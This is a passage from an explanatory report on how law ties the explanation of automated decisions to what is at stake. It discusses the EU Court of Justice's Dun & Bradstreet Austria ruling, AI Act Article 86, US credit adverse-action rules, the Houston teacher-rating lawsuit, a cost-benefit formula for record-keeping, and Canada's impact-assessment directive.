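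An organisation can't answer a request by just sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the system is, the organisation must still describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used.

The Court objected to formulas that readers can't follow. The invented lender's points table fits into one sentence, and most applicants could do the sum themselves, so a letter containing the table would probably satisfy the judgment. But if a model has several hundred inputs, the organisation has to find a simpler explanation that is still true.

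The Court suggested that, for profiling of the kind CK faced, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

The suggestion is fairly cautious. The Court left the finding to the judges in Vienna and didn't address how many counterfactuals an organisation must give or who chooses them. The lender therefore keeps the power to choose them, which Barocas and colleagues criticised.

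The opening sentence of Article 15(1) provides part of the remedy, because it gives people access to their personal data. The Court pointed out that the right to check those data for errors comes from this sentence, not from paragraph 1(h). The invented applicant can use that right to obtain the three inputs and discover the stranger's payment, whatever the lender put in its explanation. The two rights work best together, since the applicant can find the error in the data and then use the explanation to see whether it mattered.

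The Court also dealt with the contradiction between CK's good score and the phone company's decision to refuse her. If the agency had never sent her the profile that the company relied on, she could obtain it through her right of access. The agency also had to explain why that profile's result differed from the one it had sent her.

The Court's formula includes the word "actually", so an explanation of some procedure other than the one used is unlawful, however readable it is. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list, and CK has no automatic right to everything she would need to prove that an explanation is false. This limit is sensible for an affected person who only wants to understand the decision, but a lawyer who suspects that the explanation is untrue will depend a good deal on how courts handle the material the organisation wants to withhold.

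### Who may see a trade secret

As a rule, Austrian law gave people no right of access where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the competing interests have to be balanced case by case and a member state can't fix the result in advance.

Instead, if an organisation believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the Court requires it to give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The organisation can still object to disclosure, but the authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. The earlier case law on which the Court relied allows a judge to order full or partial disclosure to the other party, as long as this goes no further than an effective remedy requires.

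If the invented lender regards its points table as a secret, it could send the table to the court with a sample of other applicants' files. A court-appointed expert, rather than the applicant or their lawyer, would then reproduce the score of 80, try the table on the other files and confirm that it is genuine. The applicant would receive the three inputs and a counterfactual.

It is less clear whether the lawyer could have seen the table. One possible model is EU trade secrets law, which lets a judge in a lawsuit about the misuse of secrets restrict confidential documents to a small group. That group must include the lawyers and at least one person from each party. The Vienna court had asked about a stricter arrangement in which only the authority or court would see the secret. The Court of Justice adopted neither arrangement as a general rule. Judges can therefore suit the arrangement to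 the case, but an affected person's lawyer can't predict at the outset what they will be allowed to read.

According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*, the Court of Justice ruled on 19 March 2026 that an organisation may also refuse a request for access as abusive if the person made it solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. The case concerned a man who had entered his data in a form on a German optical company's website. A loan applicant who asks for an explanation because they want the loan is in a much stronger position, since the right exists to help people understand and contest decisions.

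### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in Article 15(1)(h) is certain only where software decides alone. The invented lender has an operator who can override the score, so it could argue that its refusals fall outside the rule. The EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. Its Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation even when a human made the decision, provided it was made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems.

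The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand that the organisation that used the system give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. To explain the system's role in the invented refusal, the organisation would have to mention that an operator saw the score of 80 and could have overridden it. The applicant would then have good reason to ask what the operator did with the hospital letter.

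The relevant systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those under its critical infrastructure entry. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the annex includes systems for judging people's creditworthiness and for deciding on public benefits, promotion or dismissal at work. The credit entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The invented lender's scoring system would be on the list if it counts as AI, but a hand-written points table might not count.

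It is hard to say when people can start using this right. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the EU published a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the package postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duties attached to them. For systems in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027.

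The European Union's amending law does not change Article 86 or list it among the postponed provisions, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not yet apply. A refused applicant could argue that the lender's system only has to appear in Annex III. The lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so Article 86 does not yet cover any decisions. Both readings are arguable, and a lawyer would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone until the point is settled.

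An exemption in the same law may matter more in the long run. It covers high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use before the classification rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If that exemption extends to Article 86, as its broad wording suggests, a lender that installs its scoring system in November 2027 and never redesigns it would owe applicants no explanation under the AI Act. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for use by public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. Applicants to private lenders with old systems would still depend on the GDPR for an explanation.

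### Principal reasons in US credit law

American lenders work under an older and much more specific rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. When it gives reasons, it can't just cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

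The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It offers no evidence for that figure. The advice makes no difference to the invented lender, which scores only three factors. But a lender whose model uses hundreds of inputs will leave out nearly all of them if it follows the advice, so the method of choosing the four becomes very important.

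The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It must name a factor even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car. None of these comments exempts complicated models. But a lender with such a model may not know its own principal reasons if two methods of estimating each input's contribution disagree about which input matters most, as SHAP and LIME did in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*.

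Even with a simple points table, the principal reason depends on whether the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed or with all applicants. The commentary allows either comparison. In both cases, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of the comparison group.

Suppose that applicants who narrowly passed at the invented lender averaged £42,500 in income, three missed payments and four years at their address. All applicants averaged £35,000, half a missed payment and three years. The table converts these figures into points.

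| Factor | Applicant | Average, people who just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 170 | −50 | 140 | −20 |
| Missed payments | −60 | −90 | +30 | −15 | −45 |
| Years at address | 20 | 20 | 0 | 15 | +5 |
| Total | 80 | 100 | −20 | 140 | −60 |

The reasons in the lender's letter depend on whom it compares the applicant with, and either letter would comply. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant scores 50 points lower on income and 30 higher on missed payments, so income is the only reason the lender has to give. Compared with all applicants, they score 45 points lower on missed payments and 20 lower on income, so the letter lists missed payments first and income second.

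The averages in the earlier example produced the opposite pattern, so neither method consistently favours one kind of reason. The reasons selected depend on who else applied for loans, which the applicant doesn't know and can't influence. The applicant can't check the selection either, because only the lender has the averages, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to disclose them or the method it used.

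The choice matters if the lender has mistakenly counted a stranger's missed payment against the applicant. Correcting the mistake would raise the score to 110 and win the applicant the loan. Either letter would be lawful, but an applicant whose letter gives "income" as the only reason has no cause to check their payment history, whereas one whose letter begins with missed payments would probably look there first.

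A lender could also use a third method if its results are "substantially similar to either" of the two. This is a weak constraint when the two disagree, as they do here. Requiring the lender to report every factor on which the applicant fell short under either comparison would add one line to the invented lender's letter.

When a lender combines scores with human judgment, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the lender refuses on the score alone, the reasons must be scored factors. If the score falls into a middle band and the lender refuses after a person reviews the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the review.

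The same missed payments and hospital letter could therefore lead to different notices, depending on how the lender organises its work. If operators formally review every score between 80 and 100, the lender must also report the factors the operator considered. If it treats a score of 80 as a refusal and an override as a rare favour, it could probably report the scored factors alone, and the applicant would not learn what happened to the letter.

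A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. These factors explain the score, and the lender must still list its own reasons for refusing the loan. Even together, the two lists give a lawyer little to work with. Neither includes the points table, so an expert cannot reproduce the lender's decision from the letter.

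### The Houston teachers

The case for letting people reproduce a decision is strongest when a public body may take away someone's livelihood, as in Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion*, 2017). From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and placed the teacher in one of five categories based on the resulting score. A teacher who scored below −2 was "well below" expectations.

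In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Over the next few years it removed 20% to 25% of such teachers annually. The district argued that a score was only one factor and that a hearing officer was free to disregard it. The judge didn't believe that any officer could freely disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher.

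SAS treated its algorithms and source code as trade secrets and showed them to neither the teachers nor the district. The district gave teachers a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports, and a list of the students linked to them, showing how much of each student's teaching they were responsible for. The district conceded that teachers could not recalculate their scores from this information. The teachers' expert also failed to recalculate the scores, despite having much better access to the code. No one at the district checked the scores that SAS delivered.

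The union and nine teachers sued under the US Constitution's guarantee that a state won't deprive anyone of property without due process of law. Most of the teachers' contracts gave them a property interest in their jobs. The federal appeals court for the region had held in earlier cases that a public employer that dismisses a teacher must give the cause in enough detail for the teacher "to show any error that may exist".

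The judge found the closest precedent in a case about drug tests, Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after laboratory tests showed traces of cocaine in their urine. They learned about the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but they couldn't have the samples retested because they had been destroyed. The appeals court held that due process gave them the right to an independent test, since a mix-up or a faulty analysis was probably their only defence. The US District Court agreed with the teachers that the same principle applied to their scores, so a general account of how the model worked could not replace the chance to check a particular result.

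To be sure of her own score, a Houston teacher would have needed the data behind every teacher's score in the district. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score on its own, because any correction meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's results. The judge inferred that a mistake about one teacher could alter every other teacher's score. At the invented lender, nobody's points depend on anyone else's. A small mistake could also have large effects in Houston, where scores of −1.99 and −2.01 led to different ratings although the difference between them meant nothing.

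The teachers were entitled to check "accuracy", by which the judge meant that SAS had followed its own method correctly, with the right data and properly working software. Safety certifiers call this verification. The teachers had no claim to what certifiers call validation, which here would mean checking whether the method measured good teaching. They argued that the model was biased against teachers of certain classes and gave unstable results, but they lost on this question. The judge replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with effectiveness as tests measure it.

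On 4 May 2017 the judge refused the district's request to dismiss that claim without a trial, but decided in the district's favour on all the others. The district settled before trial in October, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing to stop using the system, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, so the lawsuit may have done more to keep the district from returning to EVAAS than to make it leave.

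The opinion leaves open how much information would have been enough. The teachers' expert wanted the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, but the judge didn't order SAS to disclose any of them. He thought that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the right remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. A district could comply by finding a supplier willing to disclose its model, by choosing a method that teachers can recalculate, or perhaps by no longer dismissing people because of a score. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, concluded that the settlement had in practice ended such dismissals in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standard.

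Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company has to show its trade secret to an authority or a court, which may still keep it from the person. In Houston, SAS could have kept its secret from everyone, and the school district would have borne the consequences. The American approach puts pressure on the customer to buy a system that people can check. But it works only where the customer has constitutional duties, and a private lender or employer doesn't owe anyone due process under the Fourteenth Amendment.

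The US District Court in the Houston case mentions a case with a different result, State v. Loomis (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a secret computerised risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. Under the reasoning of the two cases, the more a decision depends on the score, the more the person must be able to check. The invented lender's refusals follow the score unless an operator intervenes, so they would be closer to the Houston case than to Loomis.

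### Individual explanations and systemic faults

These rights all leave much of the work to the affected person. CK had to complain, fight the agency in court and then sue again to have her victory enforced. More than five years passed between the final Austrian ruling and the judgment of the Court of Justice, which sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would do this over a contract for €10 a month. People with the least time and money are presumably the least likely to try, so an organisation can keep making the same mistake about people who never complain.

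An explanation of one case also can't show how a system treats groups. The invented lender could give a correct explanation to every newcomer it refused without any of them seeing a pattern. In Houston, even a complete file on one teacher would not have included an error in a colleague's data that lowered her score. On this view, money spent on letters to individuals would do more good if spent on audits.

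But audits also miss some errors. An auditor's table of applications can't show that the missed payment was a stranger's, which only the applicant knows, or that the applicant was in hospital, until the applicant mentions it. If people were never shown their own data and the reasons for the decision, oversight would lose the help of those best placed to notice this kind of error.

Individual cases can also reveal systemic faults if they reach somebody with the power to look further. CK's claim led the Court of Justice to reject a rule that had limited access for everyone in Austria. The teachers' lawsuit established that their employer never checked the scores and couldn't correct one without rerunning them all. But establishing this took a union with more than 6,100 members, expert witnesses and a court's power to obtain evidence. The general descriptions Houston sent its teachers would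 not have been enough.

The objection is therefore a good reason to have audits as well as individual explanations, and to take some of the work off the person. American lenders already have to contact refused applicants without being asked, which helps those who wouldn't have known to ask. The invented lender could also use each successful complaint to find and correct other scores with the same fault before anyone else has to complain.

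## Why should the stakes set the level of detail, and how are stakes measured?

The phone company refused CK a contract for €10 a month, whereas Houston could dismiss teachers over their scores. Most people would expect the teachers to get more information than CK. The usual argument for this is proportionality. Records and explanations take time and money, so organisations should provide the most detail where a mistake would do the most harm. This principle is hard to apply because someone has to decide how much more detail a job warrants than a phone contract.

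### Choosing a level of explanation in three steps

*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for deciding how much to explain. An organisation first describes the context: who will receive the explanation and how much time and expertise they have, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether the organisation needs explanations for its own purposes, such as getting a safety certificate. It then examines what the available technical tools can do. Finally, it weighs the costs and chooses how to explain the system as a whole and its individual decisions.

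Technical limits can rule out an explanation that the context calls for. Beaudouin and colleagues warn that an explanation from a tool such as LIME is not guaranteed to match what the model did. An organisation whose decisions can do serious harm may therefore have to change the model, for example by building in rules written by experts.

They count seven kinds of cost: designing the explanation, losing accuracy, keeping logs, exposing trade secrets, helping people game the system, being bound in future by the reasons given today, and slowing innovation. The benefits of an explanation generally grow with the harm a system can do. Finding the cause of a serious accident justifies a very detailed explanation, but finding out why Netflix recommended a series does not.

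Beaudouin and colleagues argue that the best explanation is the one whose benefits to society most exceed its costs. A lender bears the cost of keeping records but not the loss to an applicant it wrongly refuses, so a lender that considered only its own interests would probably record too little. They give this as a reason for regulation.

### A formula for the value of detail

Beaudouin and colleagues think that many of the costs are hard to quantify, and suggest rating them as low, medium or high. Putting numbers on the comparison, even invented ones, makes it clearer which factors matter most:

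Value of extra detail = (number of decisions × error rate × rise in the share of errors corrected × loss per error) − cost of recording and reading

Suppose a city issues parking fines automatically, and a social services department uses software to help decide which children to refer to a court that can take them into care. Both are considering keeping a more detailed record of each case.

| | Parking fines | Care referrals |
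|---|---|---|
| Decisions per year | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 100 |
| Rise in the share corrected | 20 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Additional errors corrected | 2,000 | 20 |
| Loss per error | €50 | €200,000 |
| Total loss avoided | €100,000 | €4,000,000 |
| Most worth spending per case | €0.10 | €2,000 |

The limit per case is 20,000 times as high for referrals as for fines, because each error costs 4,000 times as much and errors are five times as common. If a clerk costs €36 an hour, the €0.10 limit for a fine pays for ten seconds of reading, and the €2,000 limit for a referral pays for more than 55 hours. Ten seconds is too short to study a file, but software can cheaply store a photograph, the time and the place for every fine. If 2% of drivers contest their fines and clerks read only those files, the budget allows €5 per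 file before storage costs, enough for about eight minutes of reading.

The same calculation applies to each further item. If the photograph accounts for the whole 20-point rise and storing the camera's settings would add one more point, the settings would be worth half a cent per fine. For a referral, an item that added one point would be worth €100.

The U.S. Supreme Court compared similar quantities in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). Eldridge had lost his disability benefits and argued that the government should have given him a hearing before it stopped paying. The Court considered how much the benefits mattered to him, the risk of a mistake and how far a hearing would reduce it, and the burden on the government. It held that cost alone doesn't settle such a question, but that at some point the cost of a safeguard may outweigh its benefit, and it ruled against Eldridge. The Court's reasoning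 about hearings applies equally well to records.

### Where the formula falls short

The €200,000 stands in for a child's separation from their parents, or for abuse that continued because nobody made a referral. A department can choose a higher figure, but no sum of money is equivalent to these losses.

The loss per error is also an average, which can hide large differences in harm between drivers. If one wrong fine in every hundred costs a driver a job worth €5,000, the average loss roughly doubles, from €50 to €100, and so does the limit per case. But spending an extra €0.10 on every driver's file does little for the one who loses a job. It would make more sense to ask drivers whether a fine would have serious consequences and to look more closely at the cases of those who say yes.

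The formula also leaves out correct decisions that an overseer wrongly reverses. The department makes 1,900 correct decisions a year. If the extra detail leads staff to reverse 1% of them, it creates 19 new errors, almost as many as the 20 it helps to correct. If all errors cost the same, the limit then falls from €2,000 to €100 per referral.

Every input is uncertain, including the error rate, which an organisation can't estimate without good records. In Eldridge's case, the two sides used very different figures for how often officials reversed a decision. The rate was 58.6% among people who appealed after officials had reconsidered their case. It was 12.2% among all denials of benefits, and 3.3% excluding reversals at reconsideration. The highest figure would justify spending almost 18 times as much as the lowest. A reversal didn't prove the original decision was wrong, since people could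 submit new evidence at any stage.

When the inputs are this uncertain, the formula is still useful, but more for ranking decisions than for setting an amount for each. Suppose the error rate for referrals is between 1% and 10%, the rise in corrections between 5 and 30 points, and the loss between €50,000 and €500,000. The limit per case is then between €25 and €15,000. For fines, an error rate of 0.5% to 3%, the same rise in corrections and a loss of €25 to €200 give a limit from under one cent to €1.80. Neither range is narrow enough to set a budget, but they don't overlap. Even comparing the lowest limit for a referral with the highest for a fine, a referral warrants about 14 times as much spending.

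### The components of stakes

The loss per error combines several things that are easier to judge separately. One is severity, or how bad the harm is while it lasts. Canadian courts have held that severity affects what written reasons must contain as well as how long they should be. In Mason v. Canada, a tribunal's interpretation of a provision could expose people to deportation. According to Mondaq's *Reasonableness prevails but it's starting to look like correctness*, the tribunal therefore had to give more thorough reasons than it might have needed in a lower-stakes case. The law firm WeirFoulds adds that the tribunal's reasons had to show that it had considered the consequences and that the facts and the law justified them. Torys' *Supreme Court confirms that justification is key in administrative decision making* (2025) reports that a later judgment set the same requirement for harsh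 consequences.

On this approach, the file on a care referral would have to show that someone had thought about what removal would mean for the child, however much detail it gave about the risk score.

Reversibility is how fully a later correction can undo the harm. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Eldridge would receive full back pay if he won, so the only harm he risked was an interruption in his income. Justice Brennan's dissent described harm that back pay would not undo. Apparently because of the interruption, Eldridge's home had gone into foreclosure and his furniture had been repossessed, leaving him, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed.

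Duration is how long the harm lasts before someone corrects it. In 1976, people who lost disability benefits waited more than a year for a final decision after a hearing. Duration depends partly on the records, since an official with a complete file can correct a mistake sooner.

Vulnerability is how poorly the people affected could cope with a wrong decision. The Court had previously required a hearing before the government cut off welfare payments, because recipients could be left with nothing to live on in the meantime. It thought disabled workers were generally less vulnerable, since their benefits didn't depend on financial need and they might have other income. Yet according to figures in the case, disabled workers' families had median savings and other liquid assets of only $940.

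These components affect one another. A family with savings can wait a year for back pay, but a family without them may lose its home during that year, which makes the same decision much harder to reverse. Such interactions are a problem for any questionnaire that adds separate points for each component, as the Canadian government's does. The Court assessed the vulnerability of disabled workers in general, which will understate the stakes for the worst-off among them.

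The final component is the number of people affected, which in the formula raises the total worth spending but not the limit per case. It matters most when an organisation can pay once for something that serves everyone. For example, a check that costs €60,000 to design comes to €0.06 per fine but €30 per referral, before running costs.

### Small harms to many people

Each wrong fine does little harm, but 10,000 of them cost drivers €500,000 a year. Even with a limit of €0.10 per fine, the city can reduce this harm by spending its €100,000 budget on a random sample instead of spreading it across every fine. If a thorough investigation of one fine costs €200, the city could investigate 500, of which about five would be wrong. If several of the five came from the same badly placed camera, the city could cancel every other wrong fine from that camera as well.

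Sometimes a single sentence about a system is enough to reveal a mistake. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) discusses Robodebt, an Australian welfare debt scheme whose software assumed that people earned their annual income in equal amounts every fortnight. If someone earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half, the software would attribute about A$1,000 to each fortnight, including those without any work, and could then calculate that the person had been overpaid benefits. Anyone with seasonal work could recognise the mistake from a description of the method, without a detailed file on their own case.

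Small harms to many people are therefore a reason to publish how the system works and to investigate a sample of cases, but a much weaker reason to keep a detailed record of every fine.

### Recording before the stakes are known

An organisation may learn only later how much a decision mattered. A driver might need the record of a parking fine to prove where he was at the time of a crime. If this happens with ten of the million fines, and each missing record would cause €20,000 of harm, keeping the records is worth €0.20 per fine, twice what they are worth for correcting the fines themselves.

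An organisation should decide separately what to record and what to disclose. It must choose what to record before it knows how a case will turn out, so it should consider the worst outcome that type of decision could plausibly have. It can decide what to disclose later, when someone asks and the stakes are clearer. A driver who contests a fine needs to see the photograph, but a court checking his alibi may also need proof that the camera's clock was right.

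Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of automated passport gates that compare travellers' faces with their passports. To protect privacy, such gates in Europe should generally store no personal data. Without this data, a traveller whom the gate turns away may never find out why, and it is hard to test whether the gate makes more mistakes with some skin colours than with others.

Even records made for the worst case can't all be kept forever, because storing them is expensive and threatens privacy. Beaudouin and colleagues mention a proposed recorder for driverless cars that would store only the last three hours of driving. The city could similarly delete the record of a fine once the time for an appeal has passed, unless the driver has contested it. Some of the deleted records could have served as alibis, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on how late serious harms tend to appear.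 Someone who went into care as a small child may not ask why until adulthood, which is a good reason to keep the file for decades.

The organisation can also disclose detail gradually. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, a shorter version of the paper by Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, lists tools that let readers move step by step to more complex information. A person for whom the stakes prove high can then get more detail than most people need.

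### Explanations owed whatever they cost

All of this treats an explanation as a way to prevent losses. But many people would think it wrong to punish someone without giving a reason, even if the reason would never lead anyone to correct a mistake. On this view, organisations owe people explanations as a matter of respect, and are wrong to ask whether each one is worth €0.10.

Vredenburgh gives the most developed argument of this kind, grounding a right to explanation in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to tell decision-makers about their interests, plan their lives around the rules, and hold someone to account for mistakes. To do these things well, they have to know the rules and the reasons for them. The right applies to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid and that hold power over their prospects in life, whether or not those institutions use software.

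Vredenburgh gives the example of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs and was rejected for all of them after taking personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised this as possible evidence of discrimination and complained to the authorities. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants wouldn't have known what to do with the score, and would have needed to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

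Her argument still considers stakes and cost. It concerns institutions that seriously affect people's lives and requires only explanations whose burden nobody could reasonably reject. She accepts that tailoring explanations to each person would be too expensive, so she says decision-makers should instead describe the relevant rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, with free experts available to help people use the information.

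An organisation writes most of such a description only once, so the cost per decision is low. If the description costs €20,000, that is €0.02 per fine or €10 per referral. This suggests telling everyone the rule and the reason for it, and letting the stakes determine how much more detail they get. Vredenburgh's right may not cover a single parking fine, which hardly affects anyone's prospects. But she also holds that punishment is legitimate only if people had the chance to follow the rules, so a driver should at least be able to find out which rule applied.

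Other philosophers reject the right in most cases. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming journal article, argues that its most plausible versions fail, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Even if that is correct, and a family has no right to demand a detailed file on a care referral, the argument from preventable losses would still support one.

### Accuracy instead of explanation

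Some philosophers think that higher stakes make accuracy more important than explanation. Buijsman (2026) describes their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. London points out that doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, and that patients suffer if doctors prefer an explainable system that misses more diseases. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors can justifiably trust a reliable system, as long as experts developed, tested and maintained it properly. Krishnan argues that detecting discrimination doesn't require an explainable model.

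London's point shows a weakness in the simple claim that higher stakes justify more explanation. Suppose nobody currently corrects any of the 100 wrong referrals, and the department adopts a more explainable model that lets staff correct 20% of its errors. If the new model is wrong in 6.25% of cases, it makes 125 errors, staff correct 25, and 100 remain. The department is no better off, however harmful each error is, because higher stakes increase the harm from lost accuracy as much as the benefit of corrections. A more explainable model need not be less accurate, though. Buijsman notes that empirical studies haven't found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

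Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people make the final decisions. In one experiment he cites, participants tried to identify fake hotel reviews. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they got 53.9% correct, slightly fewer than the 55.5% without it, mainly because they tended to keep their own answers when the system disagreed. In another, recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanations have done little to improve people's performance, so these results are stronger evidence against relying on accuracy than for using current explanations.

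Accuracy is also hardest to prove where the stakes are highest. If experts rechecked all 2,000 referrals and found 100 errors, the margin of error on the 5% rate would be about one percentage point, so the department could barely tell 5% from 6%. A city with a million fines can measure its error rate far more precisely. For many referrals, nobody will know what would have happened under the other decision. Even a department that relied on accuracy alone would need records of outcomes across all its cases.

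Another response to high stakes is to restrict automation. The Biden White House's archived blueprint for automated systems recommends using only fully transparent models where the consequences are serious. The invented lender's points table would qualify, but it could still count a stranger's missed payment against the applicant. Records would still be needed if a person made the whole decision, because officials also make mistakes and can be just as hard to question.

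Buijsman proposes keeping opaque systems away from the final decision. He describes a health insurer whose software pays claims that score highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Those employees can then give reasons to every customer whose claim they reject. The invented lender could do the same by approving applications that score at least 100 and giving the others to operators who can't see the score. An operator would then have to consider the hospital letter and give her own reasons for a refusal.

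This works for insurance because a customer whose claim succeeds has nothing to contest. It would work less well for care referrals, where either decision can seriously harm a child. If the software screened out some families and staff examined only the rest, no one would have to justify leaving a child in danger, and a small child can't complain. So the department would need detailed records of the cases it didn't refer as well as those it did.

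## How do existing rules tie information to the stakes?

Few rules quantify the harm of a wrong decision, unlike the formula for parking fines and care referrals. Most sort systems into classes and set duties for each class. Canada's federal government scores each system with a questionnaire. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose, and banks rank their models largely by how much the bank depends on them.

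A regulator can also state only the general principle. In a checklist on human intervention, the EU's data protection supervisor calls for "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter approaches elsewhere (EDPS, 2026). An organisation that follows this advice still has to work out what counts as high risk and what "more formalised" means in practice. Rules that define classes settle both questions in advance, so much depends on where rule-makers set the boundaries between classes.

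### Canada's impact score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and binds federal departments. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a permit or a benefit. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

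Before a system goes live, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The department answers 65 questions about risk, which can add up to 169 points, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. (The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers that oversees government spending and administration.)

| Area | Examples of what the questions cover | Questions | Maximum points |
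|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged clients, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; reversibility and duration | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, steps against bias | 16 | 55 |

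Another 41 questions cover how the department is managing the risk, such as whom it consulted, whether the system keeps an audit trail and how people can challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for these questions, its risk score is reduced by 15%; otherwise the score stays the same. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

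The questions about data carry more points than those about impact, and many of them concern privacy and security rather than the harm a wrong decision does. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and on the kind of decision, and the best possible answers on everything else, would score 60 out of 169 points (36%) and land in Level II. Adding every point for the project would raise its score to 82 (49%), which is still Level II.

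That combination is unlikely, because a system that makes serious decisions about people will nearly always use sensitive data about them. But the seriousness of a decision can't by itself put a system in the upper levels. The score partly measures how complicated and sensitive a project is, and a project could score high for reasons that matter little to the person the department refuses.

### The duties at each level

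The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to make systems more transparent and senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table lists the duties from the draft the government circulated beforehand, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The adopted directive numbers some sections differently, so a department should use it for the exact wording.

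| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice on every service channel | As Level I | The notice must also direct people to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works in general | Also an individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
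| Peer review | None | At least one expert; the department publishes the review or a summary | As Level II | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Training | How to use and explain the system, at a high level | As Level I | Also technical aspects, repeated regularly | As Level III |
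| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, the department must also analyse how the system might affect different groups of people and what it will do about any risks it finds.

The draft is stricter about Level I systems than the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under the 2023 version, a department had to publish the impact assessment and a general explanation for a Level I system, but it didn't have to notify applicants about the system or get a senior official's approval to run it.

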